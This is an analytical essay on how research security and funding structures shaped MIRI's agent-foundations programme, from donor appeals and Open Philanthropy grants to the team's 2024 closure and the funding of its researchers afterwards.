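Tenure offers longer security than a Howard Hughes appointment, with much less review afterwards. *Tenure and Research Trajectories* (Tripodi, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) followed 12,611 US academics in 15 disciplines from five years before tenure to five years after.

Publication rates climbed steeply before tenure and peaked around the time of the decision. They then stayed high in laboratory subjects such as biology, but fell in mathematics, economics, business, sociology and political science. Very few people stopped publishing. About two-thirds started at least one new topic, and almost everyone also continued with an old one.

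Tripodi and colleagues found that after researchers received tenure, a larger share of their papers drew on unusual combinations of earlier research, and a smaller share ranked among the most-cited 5% in their field and year. One would expect this pattern if security encouraged researchers to take risks that usually failed, but it might also appear if they became less careful once they were protected from dismissal. Novelty rose gradually, with no sharp break at tenure, and Tripodi and colleagues do not claim that tenure caused the rise.

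By contrast, the Howard Hughes scientists' number of highly cited papers went up. One possible explanation is that tenure protects researchers who fail without adding strict later review or regular expert criticism. But the two studies differ in too many other ways to settle the matter. Howard Hughes scientists received more money, and people seeking tenure may have been working unusually hard just before the decision.

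Publication rates fell in mathematics, which is the closest of the 15 disciplines to agent foundations. A mathematician who publishes less may have taken on a harder problem or may be doing less work, and a count of papers doesn't show which. An alignment funder has the same difficulty judging a theory group that has published little for two years.

### Competitive and block funding in Japan

Japanese professors can use both competitive project grants and block funding, which their universities provide regardless of their past results. Wang and colleagues surveyed Japanese scientists about how they had funded particular papers published between 2001 and 2006. The final sample contained 1,399 professors of all ranks. The researchers measured novelty by whether each paper cited combinations of journals that other papers rarely cited together.

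Wang and colleagues expected competitive grants to produce more conventional work, but papers from competitively funded projects were on average more novel, by about a sixth of a standard deviation. This is a problem for the claim that evaluation discourages unusual research. Competitive funding was still associated with greater novelty in projects that had gone largely to plan, where the grant had probably not changed the work. Wang and colleagues infer that the panels were selecting novel ideas, not making people more creative.

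The relationship was reversed for assistant professors, whose papers were more novel when they used block funding. The results for women were similar, but only 5% of the papers came from projects led by women, and the difference was no longer statistically significant under other definitions of competitive funding. Senior men may have been able to persuade a panel to fund an odd idea when junior researchers could not.

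The survey started from published papers, so it left out projects that produced none, which is a serious gap in evidence about risk. It also compared different projects at a single point in time, and the researchers call some of the assumptions behind their explanation "perhaps heroic".

Other evidence also suggests that funding rules matter most to people without an established reputation. The NIH penalty for risk was larger for new investigators. *The geography of novel and atypical research* (2025) summarises a study by Veugelers and colleagues of the European Research Council, which awards competitive grants lasting up to five years. Early-career scientists who won a grant were more likely to do risky research than unsuccessful applicants, but the study found no such effect among advanced researchers. This seems to conflict with the Japanese result, since these grants are also competitive,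 but winning several years of funding does give a young scientist some security.

### How far the results apply to small theory institutes

Azoulay and colleagues warn that the Howard Hughes results may not apply even to most scientists with NIH grants. The institute's scientists held posts at major research institutions, had already produced important work of their own, and were chosen through a process that let universities nominate only a few people. Few researchers at a small theory institute have a comparable record. Their standing is closer to that of the Japanese assistant professors, so secure funding may do more to free them to pursue unusual ideas. But their funders also know less about their ability and may end up protecting more bad projects.

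Theory institutes have rarely had as much funding security as the study tested. The gains in the study appeared only after four or five years. If theory takes at least as long as biology to show results, even the two years of reserves that MIRI aims for would run out well before the benefits appeared.

What researchers can do after a failure also matters. A Howard Hughes scientist who abandons a project still has a laboratory and a university post, but a theorist at an institute that exists to pursue one agenda may have to give up a job, colleagues and years of specialised knowledge. In the two-period example, even if the check is perfect, the unusual project is worth more than standard work only if a researcher who turns back can still produce more than half of what standard work would have yielded.

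The Howard Hughes Medical Institute could also spread its risk across many laboratories. With ten independent projects that each have a 20% chance of success, a funder would have an 89% chance of at least one success. Five theorists who share basic assumptions are closer to one project than to five, because a mistake in those assumptions could make all their work useless. An institute with only one agenda cannot spread its risk as a large funder could by backing several unrelated ones.

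The expert criticism that the Howard Hughes institute provided would be the hardest thing to reproduce. The institute could fill its panels with leading scientists who accepted the basic assumptions of the work they reviewed. They might doubt that an experiment would succeed, but they would probably agree on what success would look like. Agent foundations has few qualified reviewers of any kind, and those who can check a proof are not necessarily qualified to judge whether it would help make AI safe.

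## How MIRI was funded while it worked on agent foundations

When MIRI took up agent foundations in 2013, it raised its money from individual supporters, usually through two appeals a year. It had won no grants and had no secure funding comparable to a Howard Hughes appointment. Its first large multi-year grant came only in late 2017, when it was already moving much of its effort to other research.

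### Yearly appeals, 2013–2016

MIRI chose mathematics partly because of cost. MIRI (2013) compared it with philosophy and AI strategy, and judged that good work in those two fields was hard to buy because so few people could do it. But a professional mathematician could take up a clearly stated problem without sharing MIRI's worries about AI. A small research workshop cost about $5,000. MIRI called itself "somewhat funding limited" for hiring, and expected workshops to be a cheaper way to learn than paying new salaries.

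According to figures in its *2013 in Review* (2014), MIRI raised about $1.66 million between March 2013 and February 2014. More than half came from three people. The programmer Jed McCaleb gave $525,000 in the cryptocurrency XRP, the investor Peter Thiel gave $250,000, and Jaan Tallinn gave $100,000.

MIRI then asked most of the donors who had given more than $3,000 why they gave. Nearly all of the 35 or so who replied thought its mission highly important, and about half also mentioned the new technical research. Twenty-one had first come across MIRI through Yudkowsky's posts on the blogs Overcoming Bias and Less Wrong. The agenda's first donors were therefore motivated mainly by the mission.

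MIRI's income was uneven. It hoped to raise $1.7 million in 2014 but received only $1.24 million, according to its *2014 review* (2015), partly because its director chose to spend time recruiting instead of fundraising. About $175,000 of the total came from a one-day online giving event. Thiel gave a fifth of the total but stopped giving in 2015, according to MIRI's *2015 in review* (2016).

The agenda survived the loss because other donors replaced the money. One anonymous donor gave $219,000. A summer appeal raised $631,957 from 263 donors, an average of about $2,400 each, and was MIRI's most successful up to then. Soares (2015) had set five targets for the appeal, from $250,000 to $6 million, and described what MIRI would do at each. The appeal passed the second target, $500,000, with which Soares hoped MIRI could expand its research team from three people to ten within a year while keeping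 a twelve-month runway. MIRI's *End-of-the-year fundraiser and grant successes* (2016) reported six full-time researchers and a little over a year of runway that January.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit whose new grants programme was funded largely by Elon Musk, also promised MIRI $250,000 over three years for agent foundations. The gift was restricted, so MIRI's leaders could not move the money to another project, which protected the agenda itself. But it came to about $83,000 a year, or 5% of what MIRI spent in 2015.

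Some of MIRI's financial security came from its staff. A few had asked for fairly low salaries to keep costs down, and MIRI raised their pay only once it had plenty of money (MIRI, 2018). A research programme that needs little equipment and has staff willing to work for less than they could earn elsewhere can last a long time on small donations.

Open Philanthropy's first grant, in 2016, did not change how MIRI was funded. MIRI (2016) announced that the grant was $500,000 for one year, its largest to date, and acknowledged that the reviews that informed the decision were generally negative. Open Philanthropy made the grant more because of MIRI's past work and hopes for the field than because it believed in the agenda.

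MIRI still had to raise most of its money from other donors. It tried to hold only one fundraiser that year, which raised $589,248 of its $750,000 goal, according to *MIRI update and fundraising case*. Staff had to fundraise again in December to close the gap. MIRI's *2017 Updates and Strategy* (2017) puts contributions for the year at $2.29 million, so Open Philanthropy had supplied about 22% of them.

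These first years show that an unusual agenda could persist without much funding security. They are weaker evidence that it could have survived hostile reviews, because most of MIRI's donors never commissioned reviews. A scientist who depends on the NIH can lose all their funding when one panel dislikes the early results. MIRI depended on a few hundred donors, many of whom cared more about its mission than about any theorem. They were unlikely to all leave at once over a disappointing year of mathematics, though they could still lose interest or run out of money.

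### A three-year grant and a cryptocurrency boom

In October 2017 Open Philanthropy replaced its one-year grant to MIRI with one of $3.75 million over three years, and said it aimed to support about half of MIRI's budget. A very favourable expert review of logical induction had encouraged Open Philanthropy, although its advisers' opinions on balance still left it sceptical. Of the large sums MIRI received, this grant followed most clearly from a result of the agent-foundations programme.

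Rising cryptocurrency prices increased donations to MIRI in 2017. MIRI's *2017 in review* (2018) reports $5.85 million in contributions that year, about 42% of it in cryptocurrency. An anonymous donor gave $1.01 million in ether, the currency of the Ethereum network, and Vitalik Buterin gave $764,970. Three poker players gave nearly $300,000 in bitcoin as part of a matching challenge. MIRI spent just under $2.1 million that year, about $3.75 million less than it received.

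The cryptocurrency gifts are weak evidence that the donors believed in MIRI's agenda. The donors presumably thought well of MIRI, but the size and timing of their gifts depended heavily on the market. They had suddenly become much richer, and some later told MIRI that they were waiting for a better ether price before giving again.

From this point MIRI had secure funding, with a multi-year commitment, a large surplus and more than one source of money. MIRI (2017) raised its target runway from one year to a year and a half. It also suggested that long-time supporters might want to consider other projects that year, which is unusual in a fundraising appeal.

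The funding was secure for MIRI as a whole, but agent foundations was becoming a lower priority there. MIRI planned to hire about ten people over two years, mostly software engineers, for research directions it had started in 2017. It still described agent foundations as a major focus, but a year later it was hiring for that work "at a much slower pace" than for its other research. By the end of 2020 it was calling the newer directions its largest focus of the past few years. Logical induction had helped MIRI win the Open Philanthropy grant, but the grant was general support, so MIRI could spend it on engineers for the newer research.

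### Growth and dependence on one funder

MIRI used much of its new money to grow. It spent $3.75 million in 2018, almost exactly its 2017 surplus, according to its *2018 in review* (2019). It ran workshops for programmers who might join, took on nine interns and spent about $300,000 on a new office. MIRI (2019) put its 2019 spending at around $6 million and expected a research team of 20 by February 2020. Spending peaked at $7.7 million in 2020, according to MIRI (2025).

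As MIRI's budget grew, the fixed 2017 grant quickly came to cover a smaller share of it, and Open Philanthropy had to add two more grants to keep up. The first, described in Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2019), was for $2.65 million over two years, including a top-up in November 2019. MIRI (2020) announced the second, for $7.7 million over two years, in April 2020. Together with the rest of the 2019 grant, it came to $4.38 million a year, or roughly 60% of the budgets MIRI expected for 2020 and 2021.

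| Year | MIRI's spending | General support from Open Philanthropy | Share of spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | $2.1 million | $1.25 million | 60% |
| 2018 | $3.75 million | $1.25 million | 33% |
| 2019 | about $6 million | about $2.8 million | about 47% |
| 2020 | $7.7 million | $4.38 million | 57% |

The 2019 figure assumes that Open Philanthropy paid the last instalment of its three-year grant that year, as the schedule implies.

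Open Philanthropy's yearly support more than tripled between 2018 and 2020, but it gave no new view of the research to explain the increase. For both later grants, it said that it saw the basic pros and cons much as before and that a committee had set the amount by combining its members' judgements. The combined figure doesn't show whether individual members had come to believe in MIRI's research, trusted its staff, or simply thought that a larger institute needed a larger grant.

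Other donors gave less to MIRI's end-of-year appeals, which raised $2.5 million in 2017, $946,981 in 2018 and $601,120 in 2019, when the target was $1 million. MIRI's *Our 2019 Fundraiser Review* (2020) offers several possible reasons, including low ether prices, a change in US tax law and the lack of any gift above $100,000. MIRI's nondisclosed-by-default policy, under which it kept most of its results internal, also discouraged some people from giving. Several said they disagreed with the policy or could no longer tell whether the work deserved their money. MIRI did not know how much each reason mattered.

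By 2020 Open Philanthropy was providing about 69% of the money MIRI raised, up from 22% in 2016. MIRI's funding was more secure in that its funders' commitments were longer and covered more of its budget, but it now relied heavily on one funder. If Open Philanthropy had decided to stop funding it, MIRI would have had to make large cuts within about two years.

Two smaller episodes from 2020 show the difference between expected and committed money. When MIRI estimated its reserves, it counted on $600,000 from the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a charity that supports such research, but it received $300,000. Open Philanthropy had planned to draw $1.46 million of its own grant to MIRI from Ben Delo, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency exchange BitMEX. It later abandoned the partnership with Delo, but because it had promised MIRI a fixed sum, it found the money elsewhere and paid in full.

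At the end of 2020, MIRI's leaders announced that the main programme they had begun in 2017 had largely failed. MIRI held no fundraiser that winter, explaining that it already had strong support and would rather make its case to donors once its plans were firmer (MIRI, 2020). An institute with only a few months of money left could not have put off fundraising.

### The gift with a spending limit

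A few months later MIRI received its two largest gifts from individuals. MIRI's *Our all-time largest donation, and major crypto support from Vitalik Buterin* reports that an anonymous investor, who had also given $1.01 million in 2017, donated cryptocurrency that MIRI sold for $15,592,829. Buterin then gave ether worth $4,378,159. The anonymous gift alone exceeded the combined total of Open Philanthropy's four general-support grants, about $14.6 million.

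The anonymous donor allowed MIRI to spend at most $2.5 million of the gift each year from 2021 to 2024, with the remaining $5.6 million available in 2025. MIRI compared the arrangement to a multi-year grant. It expected to spend between $6 million and $7.5 million in 2021, so the yearly limit was between 33% and 42% of its budget. With the $4.38 million a year from Open Philanthropy, MIRI had $6.88 million available for 2021 without drawing on Buterin's gift or its reserves. This was enough to cover the low end of its budget in full and 92% of the high end.

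This was the longest commitment MIRI had received, and the spending limit made it more secure than an ordinary gift of the same size. MIRI had used its 2017 surplus to expand its staff within about a year, but it could not do that here because most of the money was unavailable. The disadvantage is that MIRI could not have spent the full $15.6 million on a promising idea in 2021, however urgent it seemed.

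The donor restricted only when MIRI could spend the money. MIRI announced no condition about which research the gift should support, so its leaders could spend each year's $2.5 million on agent foundations, engineers or work they had not yet planned. The gift was still paying out when MIRI closed the agent-foundations team in 2024, and its last and largest instalment became available the following year.

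Neither donor's reasons are public. But both had supported MIRI before, and they gave this money soon after MIRI said it was looking for a new strategy, so they were probably backing its people more than any particular plan. High cryptocurrency prices must have helped again.

### What the agenda produced

MIRI produced its best-known result in agent foundations during the years when it raised money through yearly appeals. In late 2015 its researchers split the problem of logical uncertainty in two. The first part was to make probabilities respect known logical relationships. For example, if a calculation cannot output both a 3 and a 7, the probabilities of those outputs should add up to no more than 1. The second was to make probabilities follow observed patterns, such as how often each digit appears in π. MIRI had a separate algorithm for each part, and the two seemed incompatible. Logical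 induction, which MIRI published in 2016, solved both parts with a single method.

Small donors can take some credit for *Logical Induction*. After a successful summer fundraiser in 2015, MIRI began paying its research associates, most of whom had been unpaid. They included Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant, who both worked on the problem the paper addresses. Garrabrant joined the staff that December, when MIRI had about a year of funding, and became the paper's lead author.

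Three other pieces of public work followed after 2017:

- *Embedded Agency* (2018), by Demski and Garrabrant, recast the agenda's scattered problems as parts of one difficulty: nobody knows how to describe good reasoning and decision-making for an agent that is part of its own environment. It was mainly a work of explanation and gave newcomers a way into the subject.
- Garrabrant's Cartesian frames (2020) changed how such an agent is modelled. Standard models start with an agent and an environment that stay separate and exchange information through a fixed channel. A Cartesian frame is a grid, with the agent's options as rows, the environment's as columns and the resulting world in each cell. One situation can be divided into many such grids, so a theorist can compare different places to draw the boundary.
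- Garrabrant's finite factored sets (2021) gave a way to infer which facts come earlier in time from statistical relationships, without first drawing a diagram of causes. Suppose two bits are correlated, but the first is independent of whether the two match. The second bit can be worked out from the first bit and the match, which are unrelated to each other, so the theory places the first bit before the second.

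MIRI also scored its own public progress each year, from 1 for "limited" to 5 for "sizable". Its work on logical uncertainty and related questions about how an agent models the world scored 5 in both 2015 and 2016, but fell to 2 in 2017 and 1 in 2018, just as the money arrived. Decision theory stayed at 3 through 2017 and fell to 2 in 2018.

The scores do not show that money made the researchers less productive. They covered only public work, and by 2018 MIRI was keeping more of its research private than Garrabrant had expected. MIRI warned that the scores were not a good guide to its overall progress. New staff were mostly working on other things, and a field often slows down after somebody solves its most approachable problem. Finite factored sets appeared about four years after the 2017 grant, which may fit the long delay that Azoulay and colleagues found among the Howard Hughes scientists,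 but one result is far too little to establish that. The scores do count against the simple claim that agent foundations needed secure funding before it could produce anything important.

### MIRI's money after the research ended

MIRI held no fundraiser for six years after 2019. It relied on the gifts of 2020 and 2021, which lasted longer because its spending fell, to $5.4 million in 2022. MIRI had also invested most of its reserves in stocks and bonds, which did well in 2024. By then it was working mainly to warn the public and policymakers about advanced AI, and it did not know how many of the donors who had funded its alignment research would fund this work.

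In its December 2025 fundraiser, MIRI raised $3.4 million toward a goal of $6 million, with $1.8 million from about 350 donors and a $1.6 million matching grant from SFF. MIRI counted 155 returning donors, who gave 62% of the $1.8 million. MIRI had not run an appeal since its alignment years, so many of these returning donors had probably first supported it when it was doing very different work. Like the donors who answered the 2014 survey, they seem to have cared more about the mission than about the method.

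Early in 2026, an anonymous donor gave MIRI $2.9 million and Dustin Moskovitz gave it $10 million. MIRI had expected to hold $10 million at the end of 2025 without its fundraiser. The fundraiser and these two gifts brought its reserves to about $26 million, enough for more than three years at its projected budget.

MIRI did not say why Moskovitz had given it $10 million. Ten years earlier Open Philanthropy, which Moskovitz largely funded, had limited its grant to MIRI because of doubts about agent foundations. By the time of Moskovitz's gift, MIRI still supported a small amount of technical alignment research but no longer had an agent-foundations team.

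## What happened when MIRI closed its agent-foundations team

MIRI's leaders closed the agent-foundations team in June 2024 because they no longer expected its research to produce results in time, although they could still have afforded to keep it. According to MIRI (2024), the institute began scaling back its alignment research in late 2020 and 2021 and started moving towards communication and governance in 2023. Its leaders had concluded that alignment research, at MIRI and everywhere else, had gone "far too slowly to prevent disaster".

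### The decision

Two surprises in 2023 hastened the change. OpenAI's GPT-4 was more capable than some of MIRI's staff had expected, which made it seem more plausible that companies could build dangerous AI with few new ideas. The public and policymakers also took warnings about extinction more seriously than MIRI had expected. In January 2024, MIRI announced that policy and communication would probably take priority over research. MIRI explained that April that its leaders had become relatively more hopeful that governments would agree to halt the most advanced AI development for a very long time.

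In January MIRI still planned to continue its alignment research, and in April it was supporting technical programmes. But in June MIRI (2024) announced that Scott Garrabrant and the rest of the team would leave at the end of the month to continue as independent researchers. Soares and Yudkowsky had set up the team and championed it within MIRI. As AI advanced, they grew more pessimistic that this kind of work would yield significant results soon enough, and turned to other priorities.

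Most of MIRI's researchers answered a poll in autumn 2023 about when AI would reach roughly human-level general ability, and their median estimate was nine years. MIRI had published *Logical Induction* about three years after taking up agent foundations, so nine years might allow for several more results of that kind. But MIRI's leaders were pessimistic about the time left, and they also thought that existing knowledge fell vastly short of what aligning a smarter-than-human system would require.

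MIRI's senior leaders considered keeping the team, either with a different focus or as an independent group under fiscal sponsorship, in which a charity receives and manages money for a project that has no charitable status of its own. Under sponsorship, the researchers would have kept an employer while depending on their own supporters, who would have given MIRI money to spend only on the team, much as donors had for AI Impacts. The leaders decided that parting made more sense, but their announcement did not explain why they had rejected sponsorship.

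It did not mention cost either. If the team had five members who each cost $200,000, including overheads, keeping them would have raised MIRI's 2025 spending from about $7 million to $8 million. Its reserves would then have lasted 24 months instead of about 27, which still met its two-year target. In June the leaders expected to end the year with less money than they actually had, so the team may have seemed less affordable at the time. They were also hiring for the new communication and policy teams.

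### Would a pause need the research?

The closure puzzled some of MIRI's supporters. MIRI wanted governments to halt AI development to give the world time to find a safe way forward, and someone would have to use that time for research. If theory was too slow for the years available without a halt, a long halt would make it worth doing.

Soares and Yudkowsky thought that people should not attempt technical alignment at their present level of intelligence. They wanted humanity to use a halt to enhance human intelligence first, for example by emulating brains on computers, and leave alignment to the smarter people who resulted. On this view, a halt creates no urgent need for today's theorists. One critic anticipated this answer and argued that the smarter people would still want as much earlier work as possible. It is hard to guess how much they would gain from it, since they might find today's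 papers a valuable start or might quickly work out the same things themselves.

A MIRI employee defended the closure on narrower grounds, saying that MIRI still paid for some alignment research but that its leaders as a group did not have enough hope in agent foundations to keep supporting it. The employee personally thought it was good that the work existed.

Another supporter of the team argued that theorists should have their problems ready for when AI systems could help solve them. That argument has become stronger. By mid-2026 Demski found that a new version of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, let him keep making progress when earlier versions had not. However, AFFINE's organisers expect AI to speed up well-defined mathematics much more than the search for the right questions, which makes up much of agent foundations.

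A MIRI staff member had also dissented in January, arguing that research was what MIRI could do better than other organisations, at least in the medium to long term. The staff member suggested using MIRI's experience with agent foundations to develop theoretical frameworks that would help regulators set safety standards. This would have given the theory a more immediate use, but it would also have changed the team's goal.

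The supporter who wanted theorists to prepare for AI assistance at first thought dropping the team was a serious mistake. After talking with its members, the supporter decided they would be better off in their own organisation. They could raise money independently, control their budget and choose their problems, instead of working for an organisation that had lost hope in their work. Separation might also attract donors who liked the mathematics but disliked MIRI's campaign to stop AI development. These were good reasons to found a new institute, but nobody had one ready when the researchers left.

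### What MIRI's reserves protected

MIRI had enough money that its leaders were free to change their minds, and they dropped the old strategy before they knew whether donors would fund the new one. An institute with three months of funding would have had to secure donors' support first.

The same reserves had also kept the team going after the leaders' hopes faded. MIRI employed agent-foundations researchers for more than three years after it began cutting back in late 2020. During that time its leaders were willing to fund several kinds of research that they thought had only a small chance of success, because they saw nothing much better. A poorer institute would probably have closed the team sooner. But the reserves sustained the agenda only while the people who controlled them thought it deserved a share of the money.

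In the earlier two-period example, assured funding was worthwhile only if somebody stopped the failed projects. MIRI's leaders stopped a project because of their forecast about how fast AI would advance and how much theory remained to be done. No proof had failed, and their announcement praised the team's "stellar work". If the forecast was right, MIRI's reserves let it leave an unpromising approach and survive, but if it was wrong, the reserves made it easier to end a useful programme.

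### The researchers after MIRI

The closure disrupted Demski's research well before he lost his job. In *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding*, posted in August 2024, he wrote that taking part in the decision, and later applying for grants and jobs, had used up much of his research time in the first half of the year. He had not yet secured any funding and, for his own sanity, was mostly taking a break from worrying about it.

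People inside and outside MIRI had advised him to continue roughly what he was doing, so he kept studying when one intelligence can trust another. The main difficulty arises when the other is at least as intelligent as the one deciding whether to trust it, which then cannot predict the other in detail and has to rely on general knowledge, such as an understanding of its goals. He hoped the work would also show when people could justifiably trust an AI.

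He also asked readers to support him through Patreon, a subscription site. He preferred having many people pay for work they valued to repeatedly justifying it in grant applications, though he did not expect subscriptions to become his main income. At $50 a month, apparently the highest rate he offered at first, a salary of $120,000 would take 200 subscribers. Readers urged him to offer more expensive options, and one person promptly signed up at $500 a month, but the same salary would still take 20 subscribers at that rate. One reader pointed out that US donors could not deduct these payments from their taxes and suggested a second appeal through a site where they could. While he worked at MIRI, its charitable status had avoided this problem.

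Leaving did let Demski work more openly. MIRI's secrecy had somewhat burned him out, and he thought it had slowed the research considerably. He now planned to write more in public and to hold some of his research calls where anyone could listen.

His former colleague Garrabrant left to work independently. Sam Eisenstat, who had also worked on agent foundations at MIRI, now has a research programme under his own name, which has received the largest grant described here. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, a co-author of *Logical Induction* who spent about seven years at MIRI, had come to suspect by 2026 that alignment was too hard for humans to solve any time soon. But he still thought anyone who wanted to try would need the kind of deep technical philosophy that agent foundations involves.

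### How one evaluator can get a project funded

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which paid for much of this later work, has a selection process that suits unpopular research. Its evaluators, called Recommenders, estimate the value of giving each applicant another dollar, which usually falls as the applicant's grant grows. An algorithm then has the evaluators take turns distributing money according to their own estimates (SFF, 2023).

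Suppose there are six evaluators with $100,000 each. One would give a theory group $100,000 before funding anyone else, and the other five would give it nothing. If the fund averaged scores out of ten, the group would get 1.7 and probably not be funded. If the evaluators take turns allocating money, it receives $100,000. Projects that everyone likes also tend to be fully funded early, which leaves more of the later money for personal favourites. Evaluators who object can publicly disown a grant, but they cannot veto it. Tallinn decides how far to trust each evaluator and can adjust the final amounts.

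In 2024 and 2025 the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) used a main panel of six evaluators and two panels of three, one concerned with freedom and the other with fairness. It also simulated an evaluator by averaging everyone's preferences. The amounts below come from SFF's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) and *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025). The fairness panel recommended nothing for any of these projects.

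| Project and year | Main panel | Freedom panel | Simulated average | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eisenstat, 2024 | $0 | $103,000 | $0 | $103,000 |
| Eisenstat, 2025 | $251,000 | $195,000 | $147,000 | $593,000 |
| AFFINE, technical research, 2025 | $43,000 | $97,000 | $25,000 | $165,000 |
| AFFINE, algorithm design, 2025 | $0 | $64,000 | $15,000 | $79,000 |
| CORAL, 2025 | $47,000 | $71,000 | $22,000 | $140,000 |

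At most three of the twelve evaluators were responsible for Eisenstat's 2024 grant, and an evaluator with average preferences would have given him nothing. A year later, the grant recommended for him was almost six times as large. Two members of the freedom panel, Nell Watson and Zvi Mowshowitz, served in both years, but nobody publicly named on the main panel in 2024 was named on it in 2025. A few enthusiasts may therefore have supported the work until a more favourable panel arrived, though the next panel could just as easily have been less favourable.

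Two of the six members of the 2025 main panel, Soares and chief executive Malo Bourgon, came from the leadership of MIRI, which had closed the team a year earlier. The published figures do not show how either of them allocated money. But in such a small field, when an agenda leaves an institution, that institution's leaders may soon be judging its grant applications, and it helps if they cannot block a grant that others want to make.

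Half of Eisenstat's 2025 funding was to go through MIRI and half through Ashgro, a charity that receives grants on behalf of other projects. MIRI was also a recipient of the 2024 grant. It was therefore willing to handle outside money for one researcher's programme, although it had decided against a similar arrangement for the whole team.

The four recommendations in 2025 totaled $977,000, less than 3% of the $34.33 million SFF recommended that year and well below MIRI's $1.6 million.

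The Survival and Flourishing Fund offers little security from one year to the next. It requires a new application each time, warns that past funding does not guarantee more, and takes six to eight months to complete a round. Independent researchers need a charity to sponsor them before they can receive its money. The fund also makes smaller advance grants, usually paid within a month of approval, but Eisenstat's were only $20,000 in each round.

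A newer programme, Lightcone Commons, may shorten the wait. According to the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, it uses SFF's process but plans four rounds a year with less work for applicants, and allowed two months between the first deadline and the recommendations. Its initial money comes from Tallinn, Moskovitz and the LTFF, among others, so it gives theorists another chance to apply but doesn't add many independent donors.

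### Five sources for two researchers

CORAL has depended on several modest grants. Kosoy reports that it spent about $400,000 in a year, with money from five sources. Two of them, MIRI and the LTFF, paid Kosoy directly, so they might well have kept funding her if the group had broken up.

Suppose each of the five sources gives $80,000 and has a one-in-five chance of leaving in any year, independently of the others. CORAL would lose an average of $80,000 a year, the same as with a single $400,000 funder that was equally likely to leave. But with the single funder it would lose everything in one year out of five, whereas all five sources would almost never leave together. CORAL would instead have smaller losses more often, because at least one source would leave in about two years out of three. A large institute could respond to such a loss by delaying a hire. In a group of two, $80,000 is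 two-fifths of each person's share of the budget, so somebody may have to accept lower pay or look for more money.

Five funding sources also take more time to manage than one. If each requires three person-weeks of applications and reports a year, a two-person group spends 15 person-weeks on them, or about a seventh of its working time. One large multi-year grant would leave most of that time for research.

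Small grants have kept CORAL's two researchers at work, but adding a third has been hard. Kosoy sought a year's salary, overheads and travel costs for a third on Manifund, a site where donors choose projects to fund, and raised nothing. The new researcher might have worked on a theory of agents that think about their own thinking, which Kosoy hopes will explain logical uncertainty, the subject of MIRI's best-known paper. The failed appeal is weak evidence about the value of the research, because few donors on a public site could judge it and other funders had already paid for a year of similar work. But it is probably easier to get a familiar grant renewed than to persuade somebody to take on a new salary.

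### Newcomers and meetings

AFFINE first tried to bring several of MIRI's former researchers together in one organization. In 2025 SFF recommended two grants to AFFINE totaling $244,000, which might pay two people for a year, and the researchers continued to look for money separately. By early 2026 AFFINE was also raising money to train newcomers.

In Manifund's *One Month to Study, Explain, and Try to Solve Superintelligence Alignment* (2026), AFFINE's organisers asked for $179,520 to run their seminar. Another $60,000 would pay for a minimal fellowship supporting some participants for eleven more months, and a full version would bring the total to about $1.6 million. The organisers estimated that the seminar alone would provide 44% of the full programme's value, and that adding the minimal fellowship would raise this to 70%. They thought it very likely that none of the fellows would produce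 clearly promising research.

Benson-Tilsen recommended funding at least the minimal fellowship. He wrote that learning to work on alignment probably takes several years, so much of what people gained in a month might be wasted without support afterwards. He had mentored Mateusz Bagiński, who created AFFINE, so some of the experience gained at MIRI was already reaching younger researchers. Most of those who praised the proposal knew the organisers, so their support is better evidence of trust within a small network than of demand outside it.

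The organisers found money for a single seminar more easily than for the people who would run the next one. A private funder paid for the first, but a month after the seminar ended they still only hoped to run the fellowship. They then asked on Manifund for enough to pay their three-person core team the minimum wage for two months while they prepared another seminar for January 2027.

Researchers can also meet at conferences. In *Announcing: Agent Foundations 2026 at CMU*, Iliad invited applications for a five-day conference of about 35 people at Carnegie Mellon University in March 2026, the third in a series. The topics included decision theory, causality and logical induction, the last of which MIRI had introduced ten years earlier.

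### What a scattered field lacks

The agenda still has its papers and several of its researchers, and no single director can now end it, but it no longer has a team that works together all year. Thirty-five people at a five-day conference spend 175 person-days together, while a team of five working together 220 days a year spends 1,100. The comparison is crude, since a conference brings in ideas that a small team might miss. But *Logical Induction* and *Embedded Agency* both came from people who could return to the same unfinished problem with the same colleagues for months, and one-year grants to individuals rarely fund that kind of collaboration.

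Grant applications also take time from research. If five independent researchers each spend six weeks a year looking for money, they lose 30 weeks of research between them. MIRI's managers and fundraisers used to do most of the fundraising for the whole team.

It is hard to tell whether the researchers have achieved less since they left. MIRI kept much of its work private and Demski intended to publish more, so the number of public papers could rise even if the amount of research fell.

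## What counts as useful feedback on theoretical alignment research

MIRI's former researchers can now publish more and show their work to more critics. How much that helps depends on what the critics can tell them. Feedback is useful if it gives a researcher good reason to change what they do next. For example, a referee who finds a gap in a proof gives useful feedback, because the researcher has to repair the proof or give up the theorem.

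A funder who complains that nobody in machine learning works on such problems may also change a researcher's plans, but mainly because the researcher needs money. A simple way to tell this pressure to conform from useful feedback is to imagine the same comment coming from a stranger with no grants or jobs to offer. A gap in a proof would matter just as much if the stranger pointed it out, but the complaint would matter far less, unless people in machine learning had studied the problems and had good reasons for not working on them.

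Reviews often mix useful feedback with remarks that are little help. One of the computer scientists in Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016) wrote that MIRI's researchers had "no real computer science sensibilities", from which they could learn little except that they came from a different field. The same reviewer noted that an algorithm in their paper ran in double-exponential time, which anyone hoping to use it needed to know, regardless of the reviewer's opinion of MIRI. If a problem of size 5 takes 2^32 steps, or about 4 billion, a problem of size 6 takes 2^64, which is about 4 billion times as many.

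### What a correct proof leaves open

Feedback on theoretical work can test several things, and different people and methods can test each of them.

| What the feedback tests | Where it can come from |
|---|---|
| Whether a result is correct | Proof-checking software, or a specialist who reads the proof |
| Whether it is difficult or new | Experts who know the neighbouring research |
| Whether it bears on the alignment problem | Arguments about its assumptions, use of the result by other researchers, experiments |
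| Whether the programme moves fast enough | Comparison with a plan and a deadline |

Checking a proof can show that a theorem is correct, but not whether it is new or useful. Suppose a mathematician proves that an agent with unlimited computing time will never disable its own off switch. Software can confirm that every step follows from the assumptions. But the theorem may follow easily from known results. Even if it is hard and new, it may be useless, because every real AI system has limited computing time and the proof may fail without the assumption of unlimited time. If the mathematician needs another 20 years to remove that assumption, the result may come too late to help.

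### Open Philanthropy's review of MIRI

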